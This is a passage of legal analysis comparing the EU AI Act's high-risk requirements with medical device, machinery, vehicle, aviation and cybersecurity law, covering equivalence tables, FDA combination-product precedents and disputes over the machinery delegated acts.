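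An assessor can also miss a duty that falls on someone else. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) maps the duties after sale separately for manufacturers, healthcare providers, AI providers and deployers, using software for prostate cancer as its example. That layout is better than listing the two laws' articles side by side, because it shows when a duty on hospitals in one law is matched only by a duty on manufacturers in the other.

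Even a careful comparison of requirements can misjudge how much protection device law gives. It can understate that protection when several device rules together achieve what one AI Act article does, though none of them matches the article alone. It can also overstate it, because the wording of a requirement doesn't show how thoroughly anyone checks compliance.

### The AI Act against medical device law

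The table compares Articles 9 to 15 and 17 of the AI Act with the Medical Devices Regulation and two international standards that device makers commonly use to comply with it, ISO 14971 on risk management and ISO 13485 on quality management. "Equal" means the text requires much the same thing as the article, "partial" means it covers only some of what the article requires, and "absent" means it has nothing comparable. Articles 9 and 15 have two rows each because the match differs greatly between parts of the same article.

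| AI Act requirement | Medical Devices Regulation | ISO 14971 | ISO 13485 | What device rules leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9: risks to health and safety | Equal | Equal | Partial | Little |
| Article 9: risks to fundamental rights | Absent | Absent | Absent | Discrimination and other harm without injury |
| Article 10: training data and bias | Partial | Partial | Absent | Examination of the training data itself |
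| Article 11: technical documentation | Partial | Partial | Partial | The origin of the data, computing resources |
| Article 12: automatic logs | Absent | Absent | Absent | A record of what the AI did |
| Article 13: information for deployers | Partial | Partial | Partial | How to interpret outputs and logs |
| Article 14: human oversight | Partial | Partial | Partial | A duty to let people understand and override the AI |
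| Article 15: accuracy | Equal | Partial | Partial | Little |
| Article 15: robustness and cybersecurity | Partial | Partial | Absent | Attacks on the data or the model |
| Article 17: quality management | Partial | Partial | Partial | Data management |

Risks to fundamental rights are the clearest gap. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. If the hospital robot takes longer to recognise patients with darker skin, so that they regularly wait longer to be moved, the standard would not count the delay as harm if nobody is injured. *Navigating convergence and divergence between the EU MDR and EU AI Act* (Chakraborty and Setty, 2026) identifies the same gap in device law. *Using artificial intelligence in medical devices*, guidance from the Finnish medicines regulator Fimea, also lists rights risks and data biases among the AI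 Act's additions. Device law does require informed consent in clinical investigations, but that protects the people in the study, not later patients.

For injuries, Chakraborty and Setty find a difference that the table does not show. They read the AI Act's requirement that providers reduce risks as far as technically feasible as stricter than device law's "as far as possible". That seems doubtful, because device law's requirement stops only where a further reduction would worsen the balance of benefit and risk. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, also reports divergent approaches to risk management. Much of that divergence probably comes from the AI Act's wider idea of harm, which is why Article 9 needs two rows in the table.

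The mark for training data is the most open to dispute. The data requirements in device law concern clinical data, which manufacturers use to evaluate a finished device. Chakraborty and Setty find that device law does not prescribe in detail how a company must govern the data an algorithm learns from. However, the MDCG describes data collection protocols that aim to represent patients' age, sex and ethnicity adequately in both training and testing data, and a manufacturer could cite this as proof that device law already covers Article 10. Device makers must also deal with a biased dataset if they recognise that it could injure someone, so "partial" seems fair.

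The word "traceability" could mislead an assessor comparing logging requirements, because device law and the AI Act use it for different things. Device law requires a unique identifier that lets authorities follow a device through the supply chain, while the AI Act requires a record of how the system functions. If a robot dropped a patient, the identifier would show investigators which robot it was, and the log could show what its cameras had detected a second earlier. ISO 13485 requires extensive records of the company's work, such as design reviews and complaint files, but not a log of how the system functions.

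Medical device law only partly matches the AI Act's protection on human oversight because it treats oversight as one option among several. The MDCG accepts that oversight can count as a risk-reduction measure, like an alarm. Under ISO 14971, a manufacturer may add a stop button or reduce the same risk some other way. The AI Act requires oversight, and the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override it and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

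Device law is strongest on accuracy. Manufacturers must support their claims with clinical evidence, and in this respect device law may well protect patients better than the AI Act. Its protection against attackers is less complete, since the Medical Devices Regulation requires security against unauthorised access but does not mention poisoned training data or inputs altered to fool a model.

Counting the elements that two laws require is a poor way to compare the protection they give. Article 17 of the AI Act and Article 10(9) of the Medical Devices Regulation each list thirteen elements of a quality management system. Both lists begin with a strategy for regulatory compliance, but data management has an entry only in the AI Act's list and clinical evaluation only in the device list.

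By these measures, the Commission has a good case for limiting the safety part of Article 9, the accuracy rule in Article 15 and much of Article 17, but no case for limiting Article 12.

### Comparing the standards behind the requirements

An assessor might learn more from the standards, which are more detailed than the laws. Harmonised standards contain an annex, usually called Annex Z, that maps their clauses to the legal requirements they cover. An assessor could compare the annexes of an AI standard and a device standard to see where they match.

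Few comparisons are possible so far, because only one of the harmonised standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules, the one on quality management, has been published. The Commission can compare it with ISO 13485, but for most other topics it has only drafts. In June 2026, Smith (2026) reported that the international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft, while its European counterpart was only at the enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft.

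Standards can also leave the level of protection open. ISO 14971 has manufacturers identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and judge what remains, but each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. One robot maker could accept a serious collision in every 100,000 transfers and another only one in a million, and both could follow the standard. EU device law limits this freedom, but comparing ISO 14971 with an AI standard would not show what level of risk either company had chosen.

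Standards are also little help where the table shows the largest gaps. According to an article for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it is difficult to write precise standards for discrimination, invasion of privacy and other nonphysical harms. An AI standard on bias might therefore be vague, and an equally vague device standard could match it without protecting anyone.

Relying on standards also faces a legal obstacle, because Article 2(13) requires product *legislation* to lay down the equivalent protection, and standards are voluntary. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so a manufacturer can argue that they count. But a standard protects patients only when companies use it. The Commission could address this by using its power to set conditions, for example by limiting an AI Act rule only for devices whose makers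 apply a named standard.

### Comparing outcomes

The most direct comparison would count injuries and unfair results under each law. The Commission can't do this by its deadline, because the AI Act's rules for products start a year after the delegated acts are due. It has incident reports under device law, but no record of products under both regimes to compare them with.

Serious accidents are also rare, so a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. If hospital robots complete 300,000 transfers without a serious collision, that record supports only the conclusion, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about one in 100,000 (by rule of thumb, three divided by the number of transfers). A robot with a collision rate ten times lower than that would most likely have the same clean record.

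Totals can also hide who gets hurt. In an invented example, 100,000 X-rays show decay, 90,000 of them from adults and 10,000 from children. Regime A requires a check of the training data, and regime B replaces that check with a tougher accuracy test on all patients together.

| | Adults' decay missed | Children's decay missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regime A | 2,700 (3%) | 300 (3%) | 3,000 |
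| Regime B | 1,800 (2%) | 800 (8%) | 2,600 |

Regime B would look better in any overall count because it misses 400 fewer cases, but it misses more than twice as many children's cases.

The Commission could gather some evidence in time by giving notified bodies the files of several AI devices with deliberate flaws, such as a training set without children or a log that fails to record when a doctor overrules the program. Some assessors would apply device law alone and others would apply both laws. If the two groups caught a given flaw equally often, that would support limiting the AI Act rule concerned. The exercise would test how compliance is proved as well as what the laws require, but it would not test monitoring or penalties after sale. Assessors who knew about the exercise might also look harder than usual.

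EU data protection law offers some support for comparing how laws work in practice as well as how they are worded. Companies may send personal data to a country outside the EU if the Commission finds that country's protection adequate. In *Schrems* (2015), the Court of Justice held that adequate protection means protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. The foreign country may use different means, but they must be effective in practice.

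### Can a surplus on one hazard offset a deficit on another?

The answer depends on how the two conditions in Article 2(13) fit together. The equal-protection condition requires equal protection for the requirement concerned, and the overall-level condition requires that the AI Act's overall level of protection not be reduced.

A manufacturer could argue that the word "overall" allows stronger protection in one area to offset weaker protection in another. If product law already matches every requirement that the Commission switches off, the overall level of protection cannot fall, so the overall-level condition would be pointless unless it called for some weighing of gains and losses. Safety law often accepts such weighing. Device law allows risks that a device's benefits outweigh, and US aviation rules let a manufacturer depart from an airworthiness provision if compensating factors provide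 "an equivalent level of safety". On this view, device law's demanding clinical evidence requirements could make up for its limited rules on training data.

The argument against offsetting is stronger. Both conditions must hold, so a product law that fails the equal-protection condition falls short however generously "overall" is read. In one recital, the European Union's legislators wrote that the delegated acts must ensure "the level of protection" is not reduced, without the word "overall". In another, they said they aimed to simplify the rules without reducing protection from "AI-related risks", so extra protection from electric shock should not count at all.

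The word "overall" can matter without permitting offsets, because some requirements support others. Suppose device law somehow protected patients from injury as well as Article 12 does, and the Commission removed the automatic logs that Article 12 requires. Hospitals would still have a duty to keep logs, since the clause does not cover deployers' duties, but there would be none to keep. Manufacturers would also lose evidence for spotting discrimination, which they must report under the AI Act. The equal-protection condition might not prevent that damage if the comparison covered only injuries, but the overall-level condition would.

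Offsetting also moves protection from one person to another. In the X-ray example, adults gain from the stricter accuracy test, but the children whose decay goes unnoticed get nothing. In its second *Schrems* judgment (2020), the Court of Justice struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States partly because people in the EU lacked an effective remedy there, even though the arrangement imposed privacy duties on companies. The case concerned fundamental rights and applied a different legal test, so it is only a guide, but it suggests that the Court may be unwilling to accept one protection in place of another.

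A workable rule is to allow substitution but not offsetting. Device law may use a different method if it addresses the same hazard for the same people. For example, a clinical study large enough to measure the program's accuracy in children separately could reasonably replace part of the training-data check. A better result for adults or a stronger lifting cable could not, because the first concerns different people and the second a different hazard.

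### Two American precedents

The FDA has faced a similar problem with combination products, such as prefilled syringes, which join a drug or biological product to a device. The FDA's manufacturing rules for drugs and its quality rules for devices both apply to a prefilled syringe, and they overlap a good deal. Since 2013, 21 CFR Part 4 has let the manufacturer either follow both sets separately or follow one in full and add specified parts of the other.

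| System the manufacturer runs in full | What it must add |
|---|---|
| Drug manufacturing rules | Management responsibility, design controls, purchasing controls, corrective and preventive action, installation, servicing |
| Device quality rules | Testing of ingredients and containers, calculation of yield, tamper-evident packaging, expiry dates, testing before release, stability testing, special testing (for sterility, for example), reserve samples |

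The manufacturer adds each part only where it is relevant, so a syringe maker can leave out a part on installation. A manufacturer that shows it has satisfied the named parts does not have to prove compliance with the rest of the second set.

The FDA compared the drug and device rules itself and listed the requirements in each that the other lacks, so manufacturers don't judge equivalence case by case. Complaint handling is on neither list because both sets of rules already require it. Design controls are on the list for drug companies because the drug rules have no real equivalent. Part 4 does not let strength in one area make up for a gap in another, so a company with good batch testing still has to show that it designed a syringe's plunger properly.

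Part 4 also requires a factory that makes only the plunger to follow the device rules in full, and it allows the combined system only once the drug and device parts are at the same site. If the rules conflict, the ones most specific to the part in question prevail.

The FDA's task was easier than the Commission's in one important way, because the FDA had to compare only requirements. The same agency enforces whichever system the manufacturer picks, under the same statute. When the Commission limits an AI Act duty, it also removes the penalty for breaching that duty.

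The second, newer precedent dates from 2 February 2026, when the FDA replaced most of its own quality system rule for devices with ISO 13485, which it incorporated into US law by reference. It had concluded that the standard's requirements were, "when taken in totality, substantially similar" to its own. Comparing the two as wholes is risky, but the FDA also kept or added rules on labelling and packaging, complaint and servicing records, and unique device identifiers, where it thought the standard was not specific enough. It also changed Part 4 to refer to the new rule, so drug companies that make prefilled syringes now look to clauses of ISO 13485 for the device requirements they must also meet.

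The change affected the requirements, but the FDA still enforces them. A manufacturer with an ISO 13485 certificate still faces FDA inspections, and the US statute prevails if the standard conflicts with it. The FDA adopted only the 2016 edition of the standard, so a later revision will not change US law until the FDA adopts it.

Under the Part 4 design, AI in medical devices would follow device law's system in full, plus the requirements that the comparison table shows are missing from it: Articles 10, 12 and 14, the fundamental-rights part of Article 9, protection against attacks on the model, the extra information required in documents and for deployers, and data management. Article 2(13) allows this because it requires the Commission to specify the scope and conditions of each limitation.

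Fixing the edition that was compared may be equally worth copying, because device law is about to change. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) report that the Commission's proposal would let manufacturers count scientific literature without peer review as clinical data, and would let them show safety and performance through non-clinical data alone in more cases. They welcome the flexibility but ask whether the evidence will be robust enough for higher-risk AI devices. One of them works for the device maker Philips, so the doubt comes partly from within the industry. The "equal" mark for accuracy rests largely on clinical evidence. If the Commission limits Article 15 in 2027 on the strength of that evidence and legislators then relax the evidence requirements, the limitation should lapse until someone repeats the comparison. The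 delegated act would need to include that condition.

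## What applies to AI in machinery, vehicles and aircraft?

The laws on machines, vehicles and aircraft are listed in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so manufacturers have to follow the act's requirements only once the EU has written them into those laws. The Commission does most of this. For machinery, it must ensure by a fixed date that the requirements are "reflected", but for vehicles and aircraft it only has to take them "into account" when it next makes rules on AI safety components.

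### How AI requirements enter machinery law

Article 3 of the European Union's 2026 regulation requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts that add AI requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation, which lists the essential health and safety requirements for machines. The additions will cover AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act because it is a safety component of a machine or is itself a machine.

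The Commission must ensure that the additions reflect "the relevant requirements" in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which runs from risk management to cybersecurity, and in Articles 17 (quality management), 19 (keeping logs), 72 (monitoring after sale) and 73 (reporting serious incidents). The level of protection must also be "consistent with" the AI Act. In Northern Ireland, where much EU goods law still applies, the Department for the Economy (2026) reads this as covering all the key duties on high-risk AI.

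The delegated acts must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's rules for products start. Parliament or the Council can block an act within two months of receiving it, and either can extend that period by two months. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to send them the text by about 2 April 2028. Manufacturers would have no guaranteed time to adapt after that, whereas they had three and a half years to prepare for the machinery regulation.

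Under the new Article 20(10) of the machinery regulation, high-risk AI that complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards or common specifications is presumed to conform with machinery law's requirements on such AI. This presumption applies until the EU has standards or specifications specifically for AI in machinery, which could be well after 2028. For now it is worth little, because the one AI Act standard published so far concerns quality management, and a company with excellent procedures can still sell a forklift that fails to detect people.

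### Which duties the transfer leaves out

The list in Article 3 omits much of the AI Act. Some omissions don't reduce protection, because machinery law has its own version of the omitted duty or because that duty never applied to machines.

| AI Act duty that Article 3 does not name | What remains for machinery |
|---|---|
| Keeping technical documentation (Article 18) | Machinery law's own ten-year rule |
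| Corrective action, and duties of importers and distributors (Articles 20, 23 and 24) | Similar duties in machinery law |
| Written agreements with suppliers of AI parts (Article 25) | No direct equivalent |
| Duties of deployers, such as employers (Article 26) | Workplace safety law, in part |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Machinery law's own procedures |
| Registration in the EU database (Article 49) | Nothing, but the duty covers only the sensitive uses in Annex III |
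| Authorities' access to training data (Article 74) | Access to technical files and, on a reasoned request, to safety software's source code |
| Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (Article 99) | Penalties that each member state sets |

The most important missing duties are those of deployers. Under Article 26 of the AI Act, an employer that uses high-risk AI must monitor how it works, tell the provider about risks and assign competent people to oversee it. The employer must also inform workers and their representatives before putting the system into use. The EU's 1989 framework directive on safety at work partly fills this gap by requiring employers to consult workers about new technology and train them to use equipment safely. It does not require employers to keep an AI system's logs or report its faults to the maker.

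The omission also weakens a duty that Article 3 does name. Article 19 requires providers to keep only the logs they control. A forklift's logs will often be stored on the truck or on the warehouse's server, where the employer controls them. The employer's duty to keep them for at least six months is in Article 26. If the Commission copies Article 19 exactly, the duty may fall on a company that does not have the logs.

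Duties that begin after sale are also hard to place. According to the full title given by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, Annex III concerns requirements "relating to the design and construction" of machinery. A maker can design a truck that records a collision, but reporting the collision to an authority is something the company does, perhaps years later. Such a duty would fit better in the machinery regulation's article on manufacturers' obligations, which the Commission has no power to amend here. A manufacturer could therefore argue that a reporting duty does not belong in Annex III. The better view is probably that it does, because legislators expressly named Articles 72 and 73 and gave the Commission no other place to put them.

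Harms without injury, such as discrimination, could also lose protection, because the Commission is to add *health and safety* requirements. If a warehouse robot serves workers with darker skin more slowly, so that they miss their targets and lose pay, it is far from clear that such a requirement could cover the harm. The Commission must take the AI Act's objectives into account, so it could argue for including such harms, though not easily.

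### The forklift and the trade unions' case

The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the transfer from the start. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, two ETUC leaders, Ståhl and Romani (2026), describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to detect an imminent collision and brake. A colleague steps out from behind a stack of boxes, the AI does not recognise them, and the driver brakes just in time. Nobody can find out whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault, because there is no record. They argue that safeguards against such failures are now uncertain until 2028 and that workers have no guarantee the safeguards won't be weakened. In their view, standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create protection that the legislation lacks.

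The machinery regulation makes outside assessment compulsory for six categories of machine. That is more than under the present law, the 2006 directive, which lets makers of even the most dangerous machines assess their own products if they fully follow harmonised standards. But the Commission had proposed 25 categories, and industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, has complained about the reduction.

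Two of the six categories that a notified body must assess concern AI. According to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*, they are safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in, where the requirement covers only those systems. From 20 January 2027, a notified body must therefore assess a forklift's machine-learning braking system even if the maker assesses the rest of the truck.

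The machinery regulation also has some requirements that apply directly to the forklift. For control systems with self-evolving behaviour that operate with some autonomy, the maker must make it possible to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct it at all times. Where relevant, it must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why.

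So the claim that there would be no record is too strong for a truck sold after January 2027. The unions have a stronger case about who can see the record, because it serves only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. An inspector could learn why the truck failed to brake, but the driver and the safety representative might not. Under the AI Act, the employer would have held the logs and had to monitor the system.

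Ståhl and Romani also write that the machinery regulation currently contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations. That fits badly with ETUC's own earlier argument. In late 2025, several industry associations asked the Commission to postpone the outside assessment of machine-learning safety functions until at least 24 months after official guidance was complete. ETUC opposed the delay, and in CEN-CENELEC's *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’* it praised the regulation for requiring independent assessment of AI in safety functions. Both positions are defensible because the regulation demands strict proof for this kind of AI but gives the notified body few detailed requirements to check against, with nothing like the AI Act's rules on training data, for instance.

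The unions also worry about the definition of a safety component. In a statement in the Estonian Trade Union Confederation's *AI Omnibus deal weakens worker safety protections* (2026), the ETUC warned that a narrower definition would let AI in workers' equipment fall outside the high-risk class. The forklift's braking system stays in that class under the final text because it meets both tests in the definition: it is there to prevent injury, and its failure would endanger people. Ståhl and Romani accordingly warn against any *further* narrowing.

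### A larger hole in the word "self-evolving"

The phrase "self-evolving behaviour" is a less noticed threat to the forklift driver, because it is unclear whether it covers most vision systems. Most learn from images at the factory, and the maker freezes them before sale. One can argue that such a system is self-evolving because its behaviour developed through machine learning, or that it isn't because its behaviour stopped changing before the truck was sold.

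AI in a machine is high-risk only if the machine needs third-party assessment. If a frozen model is not self-evolving, the compulsory assessment of machine-learning systems does not apply to it. A forklift is in none of the other compulsory categories, so its braking AI would then not be high-risk, and the Commission's future requirements would not apply to it. Keeping machinery in Section A would not have changed this, because Article 6(1) sets the same condition for both sections.

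The industry associations that asked for the delay, including the federation of material-handling (e.g. forklift) manufacturers, gave this uncertainty as one of their reasons. In 2026 they dropped the request about AI without explanation and kept only their request to delay the cybersecurity provisions. An expert group with a subgroup on AI is writing a non-binding guide to the machinery regulation. The European Commission (2025) recorded that the guide should be ready by 20 January 2027. A court might lean towards including frozen models, because the reasons for strict checks on machine learning, such as opacity and dependence on data, apply equally to them.

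### How industry and the Commission answer

The main argument for the transfer is that one law is easier to follow than two. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, a manufacturer should not have to assess its AI component under the AI Act and then the complete machine under machinery law. It describes the aim as reorganising the obligations and says the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

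This overstates the saving somewhat, because Article 43(3) of the AI Act already merges the two assessments for Section A products, so the transfer removes only the second set of requirements. industriAll Europe asked whether any evidence showed that Section A was a disproportionate burden for machinery makers, and the answer is not obvious. The industry has published compliance cost estimates of more than €1 million per platform architecture, and up to €5 million extra for some manufacturers, but these are for the cybersecurity provisions.

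In a recital, legislators gave overlap and the "specific nature" of the sector as their reasons for the move, and said protection must remain consistent with the AI Act. Some in industry had wanted the move without any new requirements, arguing that Annex III was already the right place to look. Legislators refused, which is the best evidence that they did not intend a simple exemption. The German body KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice on the final text from the viewpoint of occupational safety and standards, records that the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time, which may explain some of the questions it leaves open.

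The Commission also foresaw no delay to the machinery regulation's cybersecurity provisions, despite many requests, according to its draft April minutes, *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). Its officials said that old type-examination certificates remain valid until they expire, but that a machine must meet any new AI requirements that apply to it. The maker can get a supplementary certificate that covers only those requirements.

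### Does the transfer open a gap?

The timetable answers much of the complaint about limbo.

| Period | Machinery in Section B, as now | If machinery had stayed in Section A |
|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | 2006 directive | 2006 directive |
| 20 January 2027 to 1 August 2028 | Machinery regulation | Machinery regulation |
| From 2 August 2028 | Machinery regulation with new AI requirements | Machinery regulation and the AI Act |

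The first two rows are the same in both columns. Workers do not lose any AI Act protection before August 2028, because the high-risk rules would not have applied to any product before then. Legislators can fairly be criticised for postponing those rules by a year, but the postponement also covers lifts, toys and medical devices. However, workers and manufacturers no longer know what the rules will be, because the machinery requirements do not yet exist, whereas the text of the AI Act is already available.

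If the Commission is late, there will be a gap in protection. Article 2(2) of the AI Act excludes machinery without any condition, so the act would not apply to machines while the Commission finished its work. The Commission has missed such deadlines before. It had until December 2013 to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals in biocides, but did so only in 2017, after the EU's General Court held in *Sweden v Commission* (2015) that it had unlawfully failed to act. A government could bring the same kind of case over machinery, but that would not protect people in warehouses in the meantime.

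The gap would be harder to see if the acts came on time but lacked detail. For example, the Commission could reduce the AI Act's detailed rules on data to one sentence requiring "appropriate" training data. Machinery law would then have an AI requirement, so standards bodies would write standards for it, and a truck that followed them would have a presumption of conformity. As with the invented hospital robot, a vague sectoral rule would have displaced something better, in this case the AI Act's standards.

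In one respect, the transfer may protect workers better than Section A would have. The AI Act exempts later units of an older model, but that exemption does not extend to machinery law, and product requirements normally apply to each unit when it is sold. Unions therefore have good reason to watch whether the Commission writes a similar exemption into its delegated acts. Without one, a forklift model from 2027 would have to meet the new AI requirements if it were still sold in 2029.

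### The weaker duty for vehicles and aircraft

The AI Act adds a sentence to each of the main laws on vehicles and aircraft. Under the sentence added to the law on approving cars, vans and lorries, the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts delegated acts on AI safety components (European Commission, *Article 107*). The same applies to implementing acts on automated vehicles under the General Safety Regulation, which sets safety equipment and performance rules for new vehicles (European Commission, *Article 109*).

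Neither clause requires the Commission to adopt anything, and the duty never arises if the Commission leaves the existing vehicle rules unchanged. The clauses also cover less of the AI Act than the machinery provision does, because they leave out quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reports.

Aviation has the same wording. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 108* reproduces the original clauses, which cover the rules on airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. In 2026 legislators added seven more clauses, which extend the duty to rules on aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. For example, an AI camera that checks a runway for debris could now fall within the aerodrome clause.

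Passengers could rely on the recital that explains the aviation clauses, because it describes the additions as a correction to ensure that the AI Act's requirements are "fully covered" when the Commission makes aviation rules. Aircraft makers could rely on the same recital, because it also states that the Commission should take account of those requirements on the basis of the sector's specific features and without interfering with its existing governance, assessment and enforcement.

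Aviation law is better placed than most to cover AI through its own rules. For large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires catastrophic failures to be extremely improbable, which its guidance puts at around one in a billion flight hours. It must also certify a design before anyone may fly passengers in it. Engineers usually reach such figures by analysing how parts fail, but a neural network can give a wrong answer without any part failing. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first detailed proposals for trustworthy AI in aviation, which will give the Commission something more specific to build on than the AI Act's general wording.

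### What type approval already demands of automated driving

The weak duty also matters less for cars than it would for toys, because vehicle law requires stronger proof of compliance. Under type approval, a designated technical service must test a type of vehicle and a national authority must approve it before the maker can sell it in the EU. The Commission can fine an EU manufacturer up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, or up to €45 million for a series of 1,500.

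Four sets of rules matter most for automated driving. Three are UN regulations, which the EU helps to write in Geneva and makes compulsory for its own market:

- UN Regulation 155 requires a certified system for managing cybersecurity over a vehicle's life.
- UN Regulation 156 does the same for software updates.
- UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and the driver must be ready to take over.

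The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles, such as robotaxis and shuttles in a defined area. As adopted in 2022, it allowed approval only in small series, which for passenger cars means up to 1,500 of a type each year.

Regulation 157 is far more specific about human oversight than the AI Act. The car must check that the driver is available and warn them when it needs them to take over. If they do not respond, it normally waits at least ten seconds after the warning before beginning a manoeuvre to stop safely. The AI Act requires that people can intervene in a high-risk system but does not specify how long they should have to do so.

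The rules for driverless vehicles require the maker to set a criterion for acceptable risk and justify it. The indicative figure is one death per ten million hours of operation. By the rule of thumb for events that have not yet happened, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show with 95% confidence that it met this figure. A fleet of 1,500 robotaxis running ten hours a day would take about five and a half years to reach that total. An authority that must decide before sale can't wait for this evidence, so it relies on scenario tests, simulation, road trials and an audit of the maker's safety management.

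One provision in the same rules touches on fundamental rights. If a collision that threatens human life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put its passengers' lives above those of people outside. This provision covers what the software does once it has detected people, but doesn't require anyone to check whether it detects them all equally well.

| AI Act requirement | Closest rule for automated driving | What vehicle law leaves out |
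|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Hazard analysis, audited safety management | Harm that is not a matter of road safety |
| Training data and bias | No detailed equivalent | Examination of the training data |
| Logs | Recorder for events such as a request to take over | A full record of what the software perceived |
| Human oversight | Takeover by the driver, or a remote operator and a way for passengers to stop the vehicle | Little |
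| Accuracy and robustness | Scenario, track and road tests | Separate results for different groups of people |
| Cybersecurity | UN Regulation 155 | Specific rules on poisoned training data |
| Monitoring and incident reports | In-service reports on driverless vehicles | Breaches of fundamental rights |

Training data is the clearest gap. A test in which a dummy crosses in front of the car is weak evidence of how the software will respond to a person in a wheelchair or a child in a costume, because such people may hardly ever appear in its training data.

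The UN has also been working on broader rules for all automated driving systems. In January 2026, its working party on automated vehicles approved draft global rules and sent them to its parent body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, for a vote scheduled for June. The drafts are based on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough), an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring in service. This approach is similar to the AI Act's risk and quality management but covers only road safety.

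UN regulations also show how little effect the words "taken into account" may have. When the EU wants to make a new UN regulation compulsory for type approval, the Commission adds it to a list by delegated act. If the regulation concerns AI safety components, the duty in Article 107 applies at that point. But the Commission cannot rewrite the UN text. It can only accept the regulation, add separate EU requirements or leave it off the list, and separate requirements would undo some of the benefit of having common rules with Japan or the United Kingdom. The time to press for a rule on training data is therefore while negotiators are still drafting in Geneva, before the AI Act's clause has any effect.

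### "Reflected" against "taken into account"

| | Machinery: "reflected" | Vehicles and aircraft: "taken into account" |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission owes | A result: requirements that give consistent protection | A process: genuine consideration |
| When the duty arises | At once | When the Commission decides to make new rules |
| Deadline | 2 August 2028 | None |
| AI Act provisions covered | Chapter III, Section 2 and Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73 | Chapter III, Section 2 |
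| Easiest ground for a legal challenge | A requirement is missing or too weak | No sign that the Commission considered it |

If the Commission adopted rules on AI braking for forklifts and cars that did not cover training data, it would have to show for forklifts that Article 10 of the AI Act was not among the "relevant requirements". That would be difficult for a system trained on images. For cars, it could argue that it had considered Article 10 and preferred physical tests, and a court would probably accept a reasoned explanation.

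The legislators' wording elsewhere in the 2026 regulation supports reading the vehicle clauses as weak. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Artificial Intelligence Board's opinion, so a plain "taken into account" presumably requires less. However, the legislators predict in a recital that the Section B laws will come to contain requirements "corresponding to" Articles 8 to 15, which sounds almost as strong as "reflected". Courts can use a recital to interpret a duty, but a recital cannot create one.

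Even the stronger duty depends on someone to enforce it. A member state, Parliament or the Council can ask the EU courts to annul a delegated act that reflects the AI Act poorly. A trade union would find this hard, because it would have to show that the act directly affects its own legal position. Its more realistic option is to persuade Parliament to object within two months, or at most four, of receiving the text from the Commission. An objection would stop a weak act, but machinery would then have no AI requirements until the Commission produced a better one.

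## What applies to AI in networked products?

A product that can connect to another device or a network usually falls under another horizontal law besides the AI Act. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers both hardware and software, from phone apps to industrial machines. Manufacturers must design products to resist attack, list their software components, and fix vulnerabilities for as long as people are likely to use the product, normally at least five years. Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report attacks since 11 September 2026.

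### Which products the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out

Legislators excluded some products because they judged that a sectoral law already dealt with cybersecurity.

| Product | What triggers the exclusion | Legislators' reason |
|---|---|---|
| Medical and in vitro diagnostic devices | Device law applies to the product | Device law requires IT security, and guidance since 2019 explains how to achieve it |
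| Cars, vans and lorries | The General Safety Regulation applies to the product | Vehicle law requires a certified cybersecurity system and controls on software updates |
| Aircraft and aviation equipment | Authorities have certified the product under aviation law | Certification gives the level of assurance that the Cyber Resilience Act aims for |

Equipment under the EU's marine equipment directive is also outside the Cyber Resilience Act. The aviation exclusion is the narrowest because it covers only certified products. Hobbyists' small drones usually don't need a certificate, so they remain under the act even though aviation rules apply to them.

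The Cyber Resilience Act's medical exclusion applies to devices of every class. If the hospital robot is a Class I device, it needs no notified body under device law, and the exclusion also removes any outside check the act might have required. The act lists home security cameras as "important" products, which face a stricter assessment, so a camera could get a closer security check than the robot, which lifts patients.

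The reason for the medical exclusion is also weaker than it looks, because it rests partly on guidance that doesn't bind manufacturers. Device law itself does not require a list of software components or set a minimum period for security updates. The exclusion is unconditional, so it would continue even if legislators relaxed device law's security rules.

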